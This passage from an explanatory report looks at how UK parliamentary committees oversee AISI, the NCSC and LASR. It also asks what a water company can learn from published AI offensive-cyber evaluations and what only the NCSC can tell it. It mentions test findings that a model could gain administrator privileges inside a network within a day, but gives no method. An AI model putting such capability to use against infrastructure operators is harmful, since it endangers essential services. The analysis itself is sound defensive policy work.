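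This scrutiny can reveal facts that AISI hasn't chosen to publish, such as the lack of access to Mythos 5.1 that de Zoete acknowledged in his letter to Byrne. It can also be slow, as Byrne found when he tried to arrange a meeting.

The Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ, including the NCSC, under the Justice and Security Act 2013. Its members come from both Houses of Parliament and can see classified material. They take most of their evidence in private, and the prime minister can require them to leave sensitive matters out of their published reports. Other committees can invite NCSC officials to speak, but officials are unlikely to discuss classified intelligence at an open hearing.

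If a warning combines an AISI test with secret intelligence, a select committee can ask AISI about the test, and the Intelligence and Security Committee can ask GCHQ about the threat. It is unclear whether either committee would see all the evidence.

LASR is even harder to question because it has no publicly named head and its members answer to different parliamentary committees. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy may be best placed to examine it as a whole, since LASR's initial funding came from the government's national security fund.

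### What an infrastructure operator can find out

The public record is good enough for general planning. The invented water company can conclude from Zero Energy that an intruder already inside its office network might gain administrator privileges within a day, for a few hundred dollars. It can use the July comparison to estimate when a model with similar skills might be available for anyone to download. It can also follow the NCSC's public advice without any secret information.

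AISI's posts don't identify the equipment in Cooling Tower, so the company can't learn from them whether a model could operate its particular controllers. It also can't learn from them who is trying to attack British water suppliers, or whether somebody is already in its network.

For those answers it needs the NCSC. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises, according to ITPro. Such a notice concerns the organisation's own systems, so it can be more useful than any published test score. The company could also ask the NCSC some specific questions:

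- Are attackers targeting the makes of controller and remote access software that we use?
- Has any unpublished test covered similar equipment, and what can you tell us about the result?
- Which of our connections between the office and the plant would you close first?

There is no public evidence that the NCSC holds unpublished results on industrial equipment, though it would be the natural body to receive any. It may not know of any, or may be unable to say.

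AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, but Haigh's public warning, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), came out on 1 December, when customers already had the model. The NCSC could have warned the most important operators privately in between, but there is no public record of whether it did. This gives the water company another reason to ask whether it is on the list for such a warning, and to check who would answer the phone if one came outside working hours.
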